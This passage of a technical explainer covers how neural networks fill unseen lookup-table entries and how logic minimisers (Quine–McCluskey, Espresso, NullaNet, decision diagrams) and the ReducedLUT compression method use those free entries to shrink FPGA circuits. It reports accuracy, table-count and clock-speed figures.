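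The extrapolated numbers can also be very large. Suppose the target is the parity of 15 inputs, and training includes only combinations with at most ten inputs at −1. By a theorem in the same paper, the min-degree interpolator's average squared error over all combinations is more than a million, compared with 1 for a function that always returns 0. A table can hold only a few output levels, so tabulating the interpolator would round these values to the nearest level and hide how extreme they were.

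The preference for low degree has exceptions. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer on a product of four inputs, one of which was always +1 in training. With no other inputs, it almost recovered the full product, but when they added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the product of only the three that varied. They also tested a Transformer that reads its inputs in one direction and receives no explicit position information. Its first two inputs were p and q. When p was constant in training, it learned a blend with α = 0.55, but when q was constant instead, it learned almost exactly the low-degree solution.

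### Simple tables with seven inputs

A low degree is only one kind of simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured simplicity by data compression. They studied functions of seven bits, whose tables have 128 entries. A function's outputs, written in order, form a string of 128 zeros and ones, and the function counts as simple if a compression algorithm can shorten that string a lot.

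They first asked which functions a network computes before training. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded the resulting tables. The probability of a given table fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, so a given simple table was far more likely than a given complex one. But the number of tables with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects nearly cancel, so simple and complex tables both have a realistic chance of appearing. If every table were equally likely, nearly all the tables drawn would be complex.

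Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 entries and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit the 64 training entries. They compared three ways of choosing one:

- the network described above, trained from 1,000 different random starting points;
- the same network with much larger initial weights, which weaken the preference for simple functions;
- a random choice among all the tables that fit, which amounts to tossing a coin for each unseen entry.

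The coin did no better than chance. The first network predicted the unseen entries of simple functions much better than the second, and its most common solution was usually simpler than the true function. The second network's solutions were usually more complex than the true function. It was still strongly biased towards simple tables, since Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produced the simplest ones about 10^25 times as often as an average table. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex tables. For very complex functions, both networks did badly.

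Training seems to have added little to this preference. Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the solutions that training found by combining the frequencies from random weights with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. They saw similar behaviour on images, where larger initial weights also led to more mistakes on new images of digits, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

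Preferring the simplest fill helps predict unseen entries only if the true function is simple, because the three methods predict equally badly when averaged over all possible functions. On artificial tasks, Ghoukasian and Kratsios found that circuits they built from partial tables beat trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, but lost in others.

### Which simplicity, and in which network

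Later work has tried to define more exactly what counts as simple for a network. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a special two-layer network with discrete weights, in which every setting of the weights corresponds to one DNF formula, an "or" of "and"s. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), proves this correspondence and shows that random weights in such a network are exponentially biased towards functions with short DNF formulas. Weight decay strengthens this bias because smaller weights in this network correspond to shorter formulas.

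In this kind of network, then, the values in unseen entries are already biased towards short rules before any minimiser runs. Ordinary neurons don't have such an exact correspondence. The nearest result for them is in an earlier paper from the same group, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), which found that random weights favour tables that are mostly 0 or mostly 1, even in a single neuron.

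These measures of simplicity can conflict. A person can describe the parity of seven bits in one sentence, but its DNF formula needs 64 clauses of seven conditions each, and its degree is the highest possible. Mingard's thesis finds that the discrete network cannot learn functions that lack a short DNF formula.

The strength of the preference also varies with the type of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained Transformers and ordinary multilayer networks to find the parity of a hidden half of their input bits. The Transformers coped better with wrong labels in the training data but struggled as the number of bits grew, while the multilayer networks did the opposite and kept improving with more data. Paren attributes this to a stronger preference for simplicity in Transformers, which agrees with the smaller values of α that Abbe and colleagues found for them. However,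 the comparison is confounded, because at the same width setting the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and only they used weight decay.

Researchers also disagree about how much the preference for simplicity explains. According to the *volume hypothesis*, networks do well on new data because a large share of the possible weight settings generalise. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simplicity rather than a rival explanation. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that identifying the preference can only be a starting point because every learning method has to make some restrictive assumptions.

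For a neuron inside a larger network, all of this evidence is indirect. Abbe, Mingard and Paren trained whole networks on the function they were testing and gave them the right output for every seen entry, except for the labels that Paren deliberately corrupted. A hidden neuron has no right outputs of its own. Training adjusts it only to improve the network's final answer, and later layers may compensate for whatever it outputs. It also has few inputs, and if nearly all of them matter, it resembles the cases where Abbe and colleagues saw the low-degree preference fade.

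Why entries are missing also matters. In the seven-bit experiments, the training set was a sample of the whole table, so an unseen entry was usually surrounded by seen ones. In tables like those of ReducedLUT, entries are missing because some combinations of inputs rarely or never occur. Such tables are closer to the examples with p and q or the three voters, where whole combinations were absent from training. The networks in those examples extrapolated consistently, and were wrong on the only missing combination in the p and q example and on half of the missing combinations in the three-voter example.

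## Minimising a table with free entries

A logic minimiser takes the care set of a table and returns a short formula that agrees with it. The formula also sets the output of each free entry, regardless of what the entry held before.

The classic form of the task is *two-level minimisation*, whose result is an "or" of "and"s. A *literal* is a condition on one input, such as "a" or "not d". A *cube* is an "and" of literals, and it covers every entry that meets them all. For example, the cube ac, short for "a and c", covers the four entries in which a and c are both 1, whatever b and d are. Dropping a literal from a cube doubles the number of entries it covers. A *cover* is a set of cubes that together include the whole ON-set and nothing of the OFF-set. Minimisers look for the cover with the fewest cubes and, among those, the fewest literals. In outline, they work like this:

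1. List the ON-set and the OFF-set. All other entries are free.
2. Start from an entry in the ON-set, written as a cube with one literal per input. Drop literals as long as the growing cube doesn't touch the OFF-set. It may take in any number of free entries.
3. Keep the cubes that can't lose another literal. These are the *prime* cubes.
4. Choose the smallest set of prime cubes that covers the ON-set.

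Free entries inside a chosen cube become 1, and all the others become 0.

### The example neuron in nine literals, or one

The philosopher Willard Quine published an exact version of this procedure in 1952, and the engineer Edward McCluskey extended it in 1956. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds every prime cube by first merging entries that differ in a single bit. For example, 1010 and 1011 become 101-, where the dash means that d can be 0 or 1. Pairs then merge into fours in the same way, and so on until no more merges are possible.

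With the full table of the example neuron, the algorithm starts from eight entries with output 1 and ends with four prime cubes:

| Prime cube | Literals | Entries it covers | Entry that no other prime cube covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 1101 |
| ac | 2 | 1010, 1011, 1110, 1111 | 1011 |
| a(not d) | 2 | 1000, 1010, 1100, 1110 | 1000 |
| bc(not d) | 3 | 0110, 1110 | 0110 |

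Each cube covers an entry that the other three miss, so the cover needs all four. The neuron fires if "a and b, or a and c, or a and not d, or b and c and not d". This rule has nine literals, compared with 32 when every entry has its own clause, and it changes no output.

Now suppose that the engineer frees the ten unseen entries. The ON-set shrinks to 1010, 1011 and 1110, and the OFF-set to 0000, 0001 and 0100. A cube that starts at 1010 can grow much further:

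| Cube | ON-set entries covered | Free entries covered | OFF-set entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(not b)c(not d) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a(not b)c | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ac | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| no literals | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The cube ac already covers the whole ON-set. The search can still remove either literal, but not both, because the cube would then include the OFF-set. It therefore ends with "a" alone or "c" alone. All four entries in the remaining prime cube, bd, are free, so it adds nothing to the cover.

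Both "a" and "c" meet the definition of the smallest cover. A program that tries to drop the literals of 1010 in alphabetical order removes a first and ends with "c", while one that uses the reverse order ends with "a". Both results match all the training data, but they fill eight of the ten free entries differently, the ones where a and c have different values.

### Why exact minimisation does not scale

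The Quine–McCluskey algorithm always finds a smallest cover, but it is practical only for small tables. Its starting list has to include the free entries, because they help cubes grow, so the algorithm gets slower as more entries are free. For a NullaNet neuron, the list would contain nearly all of the 10^30 entries.

Prime cubes can also outnumber the entries. Consider a function of n inputs that is 1 whenever at least a third of the inputs are 1 and at least a third are 0. Each of its prime cubes requires a 1 from one third of the inputs and a 0 from another third, and leaves the remaining third open. The number of prime cubes is therefore

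n! / ((n/3)!)^3.

With 12 inputs, this comes to 34,650 prime cubes for a table of 4,096 entries. With 30 inputs, there are more than five trillion.

Choosing among the prime cubes is also hard. The example neuron needed all of its prime cubes when its table was complete, but usually several cubes cover the same entries and not all of them are needed. Finding the fewest cubes that cover every required entry is a set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

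Most engineers therefore use *Espresso*, a heuristic minimiser that Robert Brayton and his colleagues developed at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1980s. Espresso doesn't list every prime cube. It starts with some cover and repeats three operations until the cover stops improving:

- **Expand:** grow each cube until it is prime, and delete any cubes that it now contains.
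- **Irredundant:** delete cubes whose ON-set entries are all covered by other cubes.
- **Reduce:** shrink the remaining cubes as far as possible without uncovering anything, so that in the next round they can grow in a different direction.

Espresso can work from lists of the ON-set and the OFF-set alone, so it never has to write out the free entries. It can remove a literal from a cube, which enlarges the cube, if every entry in the OFF-set still fails at least one of the remaining literals. The resulting cover contains no superfluous cubes and is usually close to the smallest possible, but Espresso can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

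### NullaNet

NullaNet applied this approach to a neural network in 2018. Nazemi and colleagues first made each hidden neuron output a single bit by passing its sum through the sign function, which returns +1 or −1. They left the weights at full precision. The sign function is flat apart from one jump, so its slope is useless for gradient descent. When updating the weights, they therefore treated the function as if it rose steadily from −1 to +1, a common technique called a straight-through estimator.

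They then recorded each neuron's care set from the training images. The length of this record depends on the number of images rather than the number of possible input combinations. Adding an input to a neuron doubles its full table but adds only one column to the record. For a neuron with 100 inputs, 60,000 images produce a record of about six million bits.

From these records, Nazemi and colleagues built the circuit in stages. They first minimised each neuron separately, using the free entries to get as few cubes and literals as possible. They then looked for logic that several neurons in a layer could share. In one illustration, sharing reduces a small layer from 13 gates to seven. They also translated the minimised layers into Python code to measure the network's accuracy without building a chip. As an optional last stage, they divided the circuit with registers so that a new image can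 enter before the previous one has left.

They tested two networks on the MNIST digits. One had three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and they minimised the second and third. The other was a convolutional network, in which small filters slide across the image. They minimised its second convolutional layer, where each of 20 filters reads 90 one-bit inputs at a time.

| Version | Multilayer network | Convolutional network |
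|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations (ReLU) | 98.27% | 99.00% |
| One-bit activations, all arithmetic | 96.89% | 98.21% |
| One-bit activations, some layers minimised | 97.01% | 97.92% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from restricting the neurons to one bit. Minimisation raised the accuracy of the multilayer network by 0.12 percentage points and lowered that of the convolutional network by 0.29. These are net differences of 12 and 29 images out of 10,000 test images, so minimisation may have changed the answers for many more, correcting some and spoiling others. Nazemi and colleagues report only one accuracy for each version, so chance could explain why one network improved and the other got worse.

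They suggest that such large changes to the tables did so little harm because a minimiser typically gives a free entry the output 1 if it is close to the ON-set and 0 if it is close to the OFF-set. An unfamiliar input then gets the same output as similar inputs from training. This is a tendency at best, because minimisers shorten the formula and don't measure distance. For example, suppose the ON-set contains only 1111, and the OFF-set contains 0111 and 1000. The smallest covers are ab, ac and ad. If the minimiser picks ab, entry 1100 becomes 1, although it is one bit away from 1000 and two bits away from 1111. Entry 1011 becomes 0, although the nearest entry seen in training is 1111.

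The two minimised layers in the multilayer network would normally need 20,000 multiply-and-add operations. Implemented as logic, they occupied 112,173 of the 427,200 logic modules on an Intel FPGA and produced all their outputs in 31 nanoseconds, while a single 32-bit multiply-and-add took 35 nanoseconds. They read and wrote 400 bits of memory instead of 312.5 kilobytes. An arithmetic circuit that performed all 20,000 operations at once would have needed about 97 times as many logic modules.

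That last comparison favours NullaNet because its baseline is the ReLU network. A neuron whose inputs are all +1 or −1 can add or subtract its weights instead of multiplying. A 32-bit adder took 253 modules on the same chip, compared with 541 for a multiply-and-add unit. With 20,000 adders as the baseline, the advantage falls to about 45 times.

The savings for the whole multilayer network were much smaller, because the first and last layers still used ordinary arithmetic. The first layer, which reads 784 pixels with many grey levels, accounts for 78,400 of the network's 99,400 multiply-and-add operations. NullaNet therefore saved only about 20% of both the computation and the memory traffic. In the convolutional network, the minimised layer had done about three quarters of the arithmetic, and NullaNet saved 76% of the computation and 77% of the memory traffic.

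### Fewer cubes but more gates

Two-level minimisation is usually only the first stage of building a circuit. Other software then rearranges the formula into several levels of gates. The example neuron's nine-literal cover contains the variable a in three cubes, and factoring it out gives "(a and (b or c or not d)) or (b and c and not d)", which has seven literals. Because of this later rearrangement, a cover with few cubes is not always the best starting point for a small circuit.

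Fišer and Schmidt describe this problem in *New Stories on the Structural Bias in Logic Synthesis*, for the kind of network NullaNet uses. Their layers had 100 one-bit inputs and 100 outputs, with 60,000 input combinations recorded from MNIST. The standard approach is to minimise all the outputs together so neurons can share cubes. Espresso ran for an extremely long time on the 100 outputs and then crashed, and groups of 50 were still too large. Groups of 25 finished, but took several days.

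Fišer and Schmidt then tried smaller groups, down to single neurons. After minimising each group with Espresso, they used a program called ABC to turn the result into a circuit of two-input gates. These are their results for two layers, with 200 neurons in total:

| Neurons minimised together | Distinct cubes | Two-input gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,309 | 57,708 |
| 5 | 16,932 | 75,290 |
| 10 | 16,270 | 92,895 |
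| 25 | 15,129 | 140,360 |

Minimising neurons in groups of 25 gave 13% fewer cubes than minimising them one at a time, but led to 2.4 times as many gates. Fišer and Schmidt suspect that shared cubes are a poor basis for a circuit with several levels. Espresso counts a shared cube only once, so it favours cubes that many neurons can use. But a shared cube has to avoid the OFF-set of every neuron that uses it, which tends to require more literals.

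Once Espresso has filled the free entries, the next program receives a complete table and can't choose different values for them. Skipping Espresso doesn't help, because ABC replaces every free entry with 0 when it reads an incomplete table. For the example neuron, that would leave only 1010, 1011 and 1110 with output 1. The smallest cover would then be "(a and c and not b) or (a and c and not d)", which uses six literals when one would be enough.

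Fišer and Schmidt tested how general the effect was on random functions with different numbers of inputs, outputs and specified entries. Minimising the outputs separately gave equal or smaller circuits on average at every size they tried, and joint minimisation sometimes gave circuits almost three times as large. Replacing ABC with commercial software from Xilinx and Intel gave similar results. An older program, SIS, leaves the free entries unassigned while it builds the levels of the circuit. It did about as well as separate minimisation on functions with seven inputs and seven outputs, but was too slow for larger ones.

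The advantage largely disappeared on standard circuit benchmarks, whose tables have few or no free entries. Separate minimisation saved only 1.7% on average there and made some circuits much larger. Fišer and Schmidt also found that, at certain sizes, the random functions split into a bad group and a very bad one, but they could not explain why.

NullaNet minimises each neuron before looking for shared logic, the order these results support. The results also mean that an unseen entry's output may depend on which other neurons the engineer put in the same group. Every grouping reproduces the training data, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the difference.

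### Larger networks and rare entries

Even with separate minimisation, the circuits become too big for larger networks. NullaNet's developers addressed this in *Efficient Compilation and Mapping of Fixed Function Combinational Logic* (Shahsavani, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2022), using the image network VGG16, in which each filter of the eighth convolutional layer reads 2,304 inputs. That layer alone would need hundreds of thousands of physical tables, and the logic for the whole network didn't fit on one FPGA. They therefore moved the logic to the chip's arithmetic blocks, which work through the gates in batches. This method can handle a circuit of any size, but the layer no longer computes everything at once, and its intermediate results have to go through memory again.

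In *SYNTHNET*, Chen, Kemp and Kim made the circuits smaller by also freeing entries that training had reached only a few times. Their network sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, and the neurons in its second layer read 180 one-bit inputs. With 10,000 training images, the tables had about 1.1 million seen entries on average. Of these, 51% had been reached exactly once, and only 11% ten times or more.

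Chen and colleagues first removed the inputs with the smallest weights, which left about 30 of the 180. They then merged entries that differed only in the removed inputs and gave each merged entry the output that was most common among its recorded look-ups. This was partly to reduce the number of unseen entries. Before the change, about 14% of the input combinations in the test images had not occurred in training, and they thought the outputs that a minimiser gives to such combinations were a source of errors. Removing inputs raised the network's accuracy up to a point, after which the tables became too coarse.

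Next, they freed entries, rarest first, until these accounted for a chosen share of all recorded look-ups. With two layers converted to logic, accuracy was 82% when this share was 50% and still about 80% when it was 90%. The minimiser may have given most of the freed entries their original outputs, or the other seven layers may have compensated for the errors, but we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

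### Decision diagrams

Some functions are easy to compute but need a large cover. The parity of seven bits needs 64 cubes, but a person can compute it by reading the bits in turn and tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A *binary decision diagram* can represent this kind of procedure as a flow chart that tests one input at a time in a fixed order, where each test leads to another test or to a final 0 or 1. Software keeps the chart small by merging tests that lead to the same outcomes and deleting tests whose result makes no difference. For the parity of seven bits, 13 tests are enough.

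The diagram for the example neuron's full table needs six tests if the inputs are tested in the order a, b, c, d. If a is 1, the neuron fires unless b and c are both 0 and d is 1. If a is 0, it fires only if b and c are both 1 and d is 0. Both branches can end with the same test of d, so the diagram contains that test only once.

Free entries allow more merging, because two parts of a diagram can merge if no entry in the care set requires them to give different outputs. In the example neuron's reduced table, all the known outputs are 0 when a is 0 and 1 when a is 1. If the order starts with a, everything below the test of a can therefore collapse, leaving only that test. If the order starts with c, only the test of c remains. The order of the inputs determines whether the diagram tests a or c, as the order of dropping literals determined which one remained in the search for cubes.

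A rough calculation shows how much the free entries help. Suppose that a share s of a table's entries belongs to the care set, and that both their positions and their outputs are random. Two parts with m entries each can then merge with probability

(1 − s²/2)^m,

because a given pair of entries conflicts only if both belong to the care set and their outputs differ. For parts with 16 entries, the probability is one in 65,536 if no entry is free, 12% if half are free, and 72% if four fifths are free.

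Software still has to choose which parts to merge, usually with heuristics, because one merger can rule out another. For example, a part whose entries are all free can merge with a part that always gives 0 or with one that always gives 1, but not with both. The number of tests also depends on the order of the inputs. The function "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄, or …" with six such pairs needs 12 tests if the order keeps each pair together, but 126 if the first members of all the pairs come before the second members.

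Miyasaka, Mishchenko and colleagues (2024) applied decision diagrams to lookup-table networks in *Synthesis of LUT Networks for Random-Looking Dense Functions with Don't Cares*. According to Cassidy and colleagues, the method leaves outputs free for very rare input patterns as well as unseen ones, then merges parts of the diagram wherever the free outputs allow. In the same work, putting arbitrary values into unseen entries did not significantly reduce test accuracy.

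Cassidy and colleagues argue that the tables of neural networks are often too complex to simplify easily in this way, even with free entries. Their method, ReducedLUT, works directly on the table and chooses the free values so that parts of the table repeat.

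## ReducedLUT: choosing free values so that parts of a table repeat

If a stretch of a table repeats elsewhere in the same table, a chip can store it once and use it in both places. ReducedLUT fills free entries with values that create such repeats. It extends CompressedLUT, a program from 2024 that looks for repeats in a complete table without changing any output.

### Why neural tables look irregular

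Engineers first developed this kind of compression for tables of mathematical functions, such as the sine. These tables take a single number as input, so neighbouring entries hold similar values, and neighbouring short stretches of the curve have similar shapes.

The address of a neuron's table combines several inputs, which in most tables of the jet networks are three 4-bit numbers. Over 16 consecutive entries, only the last input changes, rising from 0 to 15. At the next entry, it drops back to 0 and the middle input goes up by one, so the output may jump. The inputs also come from randomly chosen neurons, so no order of the inputs is more natural than another.

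Cassidy and colleagues tested ReducedLUT on the kind of network that *NeuraLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2024) introduced, where each table replaces a small network with several layers. Raising one input of a threshold neuron can only push its output in one direction, but the output of a small network can rise and then fall. They note that the resulting tables lack the steady rises and symmetries that other compression methods rely on.

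Even so, these tables are far from random. If they had no regularity, the larger jet network would need about 285,000 physical tables and the digit network about 96,000, according to the formula of Umuroglu and colleagues. Ordinary synthesis software uses 95,251 and 53,548.

### Storing each shape once

The method that Khataei and Bazargan, in *CompressedLUT*, describe has four main steps:

1. Cut the table into n sub-tables of M consecutive entries each.
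2. Find the smallest value in each sub-table, store it in a separate *bias table*, and subtract it from all the sub-table's entries. Two sub-tables with the same shape at different heights now hold the same numbers.
3. Compare every pair. One sub-table can *generate* another if shifting all its values to the right by the same number of bits, from 0 to 3, gives the values of the other. Shifting a binary number right by t bits drops its last t digits, which divides it by 2^t and rounds down.
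4. Record the results in an n × n *similarity matrix*. Pick the sub-table that generates the most others, cross out that sub-table and everything it generates, and repeat until none are left. The sub-tables picked are the *unique* ones.

The chip stores the values of the unique sub-tables only. For every sub-table it also keeps a bias, a shift and the number of the unique sub-table to start from. It rebuilds an output with the formula

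T[x] = (T_ust[T_idx[h], l] >> T_rsh[h]) + T_bias[h].

- x is the address. Its leading bits, h, select the sub-table, and its trailing bits, l, give the position inside it.
- T_idx[h] is the number of the unique sub-table that generates sub-table h.
- T_ust holds the values of the unique sub-tables.
- T_rsh[h] is the number of bits to shift, and >> is the right shift.
- T_bias[h] is the minimum that step 2 subtracted.

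Consider a table with four input bits and a 4-bit output, cut into four sub-tables:

| h | Outputs | Bias | After subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 8, 7, 7, 5 | 5 | 3, 2, 2, 0 |
| 01 | 8, 5, 6, 2 | 2 | 6, 3, 4, 0 |
| 10 | 13, 7, 9, 1 | 1 | 12, 6, 8, 0 |
| 11 | 8, 7, 8, 7 | 7 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

Shifting (12, 6, 8, 0) by one bit gives (6, 3, 4, 0), and shifting it by three gives (1, 0, 1, 0). The chip can therefore rebuild sub-tables 01 and 11 from sub-table 10. To read address 0101, for instance, it looks up the second value of (12, 6, 8, 0), which is 6, shifts it by one bit to get 3, and adds the bias of 2 to get 5, as in the original table. No shift of (12, 6, 8, 0) gives (3, 2, 2, 0), so the chip must store that sub-table as well.

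The saving is small here. The original table takes 64 bits. The two unique sub-tables take 32, but the biases, shifts and sub-table numbers add 28, which makes 60 in all. With k unique sub-tables, the total number of bits is

k × M × w + n × (b + i + 2),

where w, b and i are the numbers of bits in a stored value, a bias and a sub-table number, and the 2 is for the shift. Take a jet-network table with 4,096 4-bit outputs, cut into 256 sub-tables of 16 entries. If stored values still need four bits, compression saves space only when k is below 200, so at least 57 sub-tables must follow from others. Longer sub-tables need less bookkeeping but match less often. The program tries various lengths and keeps the best.

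For difficult tables, it can also store the lowest bits of every output uncompressed and look for matches in the higher bits, which vary less from entry to entry. Another option is to compress the bias table in the same way as the original table.

This works very well on smooth functions. Khataei and Bazargan compressed a 12-bit sine table from 49,152 bits to 8,764. An extended version, *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (Khataei and Bazargan, 2026), reports an average saving of 80% on ten curved functions. The average saving is 94% for tables that multiply by a constant, where every sub-table is nearly the same ramp.

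### Changing free entries to make a match

In the example above, suppose that no training input produced the address 0001. The second entry of sub-table 00 is then free, and after subtracting the bias the sub-table is (3, free, 2, 0). Shifting (12, 6, 8, 0) right by two bits gives (3, 1, 2, 0), which matches if the free entry is set to 1. The chip now stores one sub-table instead of two and no longer needs sub-table numbers, so the total falls from 60 bits to 40. The output at address 0001 changes from 7 to 6.

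Each free entry removes one condition that a match must meet. If the stored values were random 4-bit numbers, each condition would hold only one time in 16, so even a few free entries would make a match much more likely.

In a real table, changing a sub-table can affect others that the chip rebuilds from it, which Cassidy and colleagues call its dependants. ReducedLUT therefore searches in this order:

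1. Mark the unseen entries as free, but leave their trained values in place. Find the unique sub-tables as CompressedLUT does.
2. Take the unique sub-table with the fewest dependants. By changing only its free entries, try to match it to another unique sub-table, starting with the one that has the most dependants.
3. If this works, look for a new source for each of its dependants among the remaining unique sub-tables. The dependants' own free entries may change too.
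4. If every dependant has a new source, drop the sub-table from the list. Lock the entries that the new matches rely on, so that no later step can alter them.
5. If any dependant is left without a source, restore all the old values. In either case, go on to the next unique sub-table.

Suppose the example table had a fifth sub-table, (1, 1, 1, 0). Before the change, the chip could rebuild it by shifting (3, 2, 2, 0) one bit to the right. After the change, the same shift gives (1, 0, 1, 0). If the second entry of the fifth sub-table is also free, the program can set it to 0, and the chip can rebuild the sub-table by shifting (12, 6, 8, 0) three bits to the right. If training data reached that entry, it must stay 1, and no shift of (12, 6, 8, 0) produces the sub-table. The chip would then have to store the sub-table separately, which would cancel the gain, so the program undoes both changes.

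Like CompressedLUT, ReducedLUT repeats the whole search for different sub-table lengths and different splits between high and low bits. It then writes the best result in a hardware description language.

The minimisers used for NullaNet never receive the trained values of free entries. ReducedLUT starts from the complete table and changes a free entry only when a match requires it, so the other free entries keep their trained values. The program chooses each new value without regard to how far it is from the old one. Cassidy and colleagues don't report how many entries change.

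### The exiguity threshold

A unique sub-table with hundreds of dependants is hard to remove because each dependant needs a new source. Most such attempts would end in a rollback after a long search. Cassidy and colleagues therefore set a limit, which they call *exiguity*, on the number of dependants, and the program does not try to change unique sub-tables that exceed it. They tested limits of 20, 150 and 250.

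Raising the limit usually saves more space. In the smaller jet network, the number of physical tables was 3,071 at a limit of 20, 2,895 at 150 and 2,786 at 250. In the digit network, the number rose from 49,001 to 49,336 and then fell to 47,484 at the same limits. The program reduces the number of stored sub-tables, and synthesis software then turns the result into physical tables, so a small reduction in sub-tables can fail to reduce the number of physical tables.

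A limit of 250 rarely affects long sub-tables. A table of 4,096 entries has only 256 sub-tables of 16 entries, so one sub-table would need almost all the others as dependants to exceed the limit. This may be partly why the savings level off as the limit rises. Raising the limit from 20 to 250 lengthened the run by only 19%, and at 250 ReducedLUT took 1.37 times as long as CompressedLUT.

### Why the training results cannot change

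Changing unseen entries can't alter the network's answers on the training data, which we can show by induction on the layers. For a training input u, let z_k(u) be the output of layer k in the original network and z′_k(u) the output of layer k in the compressed one, with k = 0 for the input itself. Both networks receive the same input, so z′_0(u) = z_0(u). If z′_(k−1)(u) = z_(k−1)(u), each neuron in layer k looks up the same seen entry in both networks. ReducedLUT never changes seen entries, so z′_k(u) = z_k(u). Every intermediate value therefore matches, as does the final answer.

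The proof holds for any choice of fills, but only for the inputs in the recorded pass. Some engineers train on distorted copies of their images as well as the originals. If they record only the originals, a distorted copy may reach an entry that the program has changed, even though the network saw that copy in training.

ReducedLUT also preserves more than its stated goal requires. Cassidy and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest circuit whose final output matches the original network's on every training input. Their program meets this condition by preserving every seen entry in every neuron. Changing some of those entries might allow a smaller circuit with the same final output, if later layers cancelled the effect of the changes. Finding such entries would require examining several neurons together, so the program could no longer treat each table separately.

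### How much space the free entries save

Cassidy and colleagues compared three versions of each network. In the first, synthesis software received the plain tables. In the second, CompressedLUT processed the tables before synthesis, and in the third, ReducedLUT did. The ReducedLUT figures are from the highest exiguity limit.

| Physical tables | Smaller jet network | Larger jet network | Digit network |
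|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tables | 4,387 | 95,251 | 53,548 |
| CompressedLUT | 3,299 | 61,278 | 51,831 |
| ReducedLUT | 2,786 | 58,409 | 47,484 |
| Total saving | 36% | 39% | 11% |
| Saving from CompressedLUT alone | 25% | 36% | 3% |
| Further saving from free entries, as a share of the plain tables | 12% | 3% | 8% |

ReducedLUT's headline result is a 39% saving on the larger jet network, but CompressedLUT saves 36% there without changing any outputs. Free entries account for 2,869 of the 36,842 physical tables saved, or about 8%. They contribute about a third of the saving on the smaller jet network and almost three quarters on the digit network, where the total saving is much smaller. Cassidy and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.7% relative to CompressedLUT. ReducedLUT changes the trained values of some unseen entries to achieve this, but test accuracy fell by no more than 0.01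 percentage points.

The two jet networks differ because CompressedLUT had already reduced the larger one to a small set of unique sub-tables, each with many dependants, so ReducedLUT could remove few of them. The digit network is hard to compress because its neurons have 2-bit outputs, which leave almost no room to separate high bits from low bits or to shrink the values by subtracting a bias.

### The cost in clock speed

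Compression also changes how fast the circuit can run:

| Maximum clock speed (MHz) | Smaller jet network | Larger jet network | Digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tables | 755 | 330 | 302 |
| CompressedLUT | 333 | 272 | 291 |
| ReducedLUT | 409 | 303 | 295 |

A compressed table is slower than a plain one because the circuit has to find the number of the unique sub-table, fetch the value, shift it and add the bias, instead of doing a single look-up. In the smaller jet network, CompressedLUT cuts the clock speed by more than half. Using the free entries recovers part of this loss by making the circuit simpler. In the larger jet network, it raises the clock speed by 11% over CompressedLUT and reduces the number of physical tables by 5%.

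Khataei and Bazargan judge their circuits by throughput per physical table, which combines both effects. If a network accepts one input per clock tick, this equals the clock speed divided by the number of physical tables. By this measure, ReducedLUT improves the larger jet network by 50% and the digit network by 10%, but makes the smaller jet network 15% worse. An engineer who needs the smaller network to be fast would do better not to use ReducedLUT on it.

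A designer can raise the clock speed again by placing registers inside the decoder, so that each tick covers only part of the chain. In tests by Khataei and Bazargan, a compressed table of the exponential function built this way ran at 781 MHz, compared with 638 MHz for the plain table. But each answer took four ticks instead of two, or 5.1 nanoseconds instead of 3.1. That delay may matter more than the clock speed for a particle detector that has to decide within a fixed time.

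### Compression after ReducedLUT

Cassidy and colleagues suggest compressing several neurons' tables together, so that a sub-table stored for one neuron could also serve another. The proof above would still hold, because the program would leave all seen entries unchanged.

Free entries can also help with an older way of splitting tables, *Ashenhurst–Curtis decomposition*. It arranges a table as a grid, with some inputs selecting the column and the rest selecting the row. If many columns are identical, a small table can translate the column inputs into a shorter code, and a second table can take that code and the row inputs. Free entries can make more columns match, because two columns only have to agree where both have fixed values. *Ashenhurst-Curtis Decomposition Using Don’t Cares* (2025) adds free entries to a recent implementation for general circuit design.

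In 2026, Khataei and Bazargan applied CompressedLUT, still without free entries, to *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, in which each connection has its own learned function of a single number and each neuron adds up the results. The tables in these networks have only one input, so their neighbouring entries do correspond to neighbouring values. Compression reduced a jet network from 63,592 physical tables to 30,858, a saving of 51%, and a digit network by 24%, without changing any output in either. The saving on the jet network is larger than any ReducedLUT achieved, though the plain tables were unusually detailed, with 12 bits for every value.

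Lou, Wu and Leong (2026), in *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization*, avoid large tables by splitting a neuron into several smaller ones and adding their outputs. For a neuron with six 2-bit inputs, a single table would need 4,096 entries. Two tables with three inputs each need 64 entries apiece, and a third 64-entry table can add the results, for a total of 192. They report that their networks use between 2 and 13.9 times fewer physical tables at similar accuracy.

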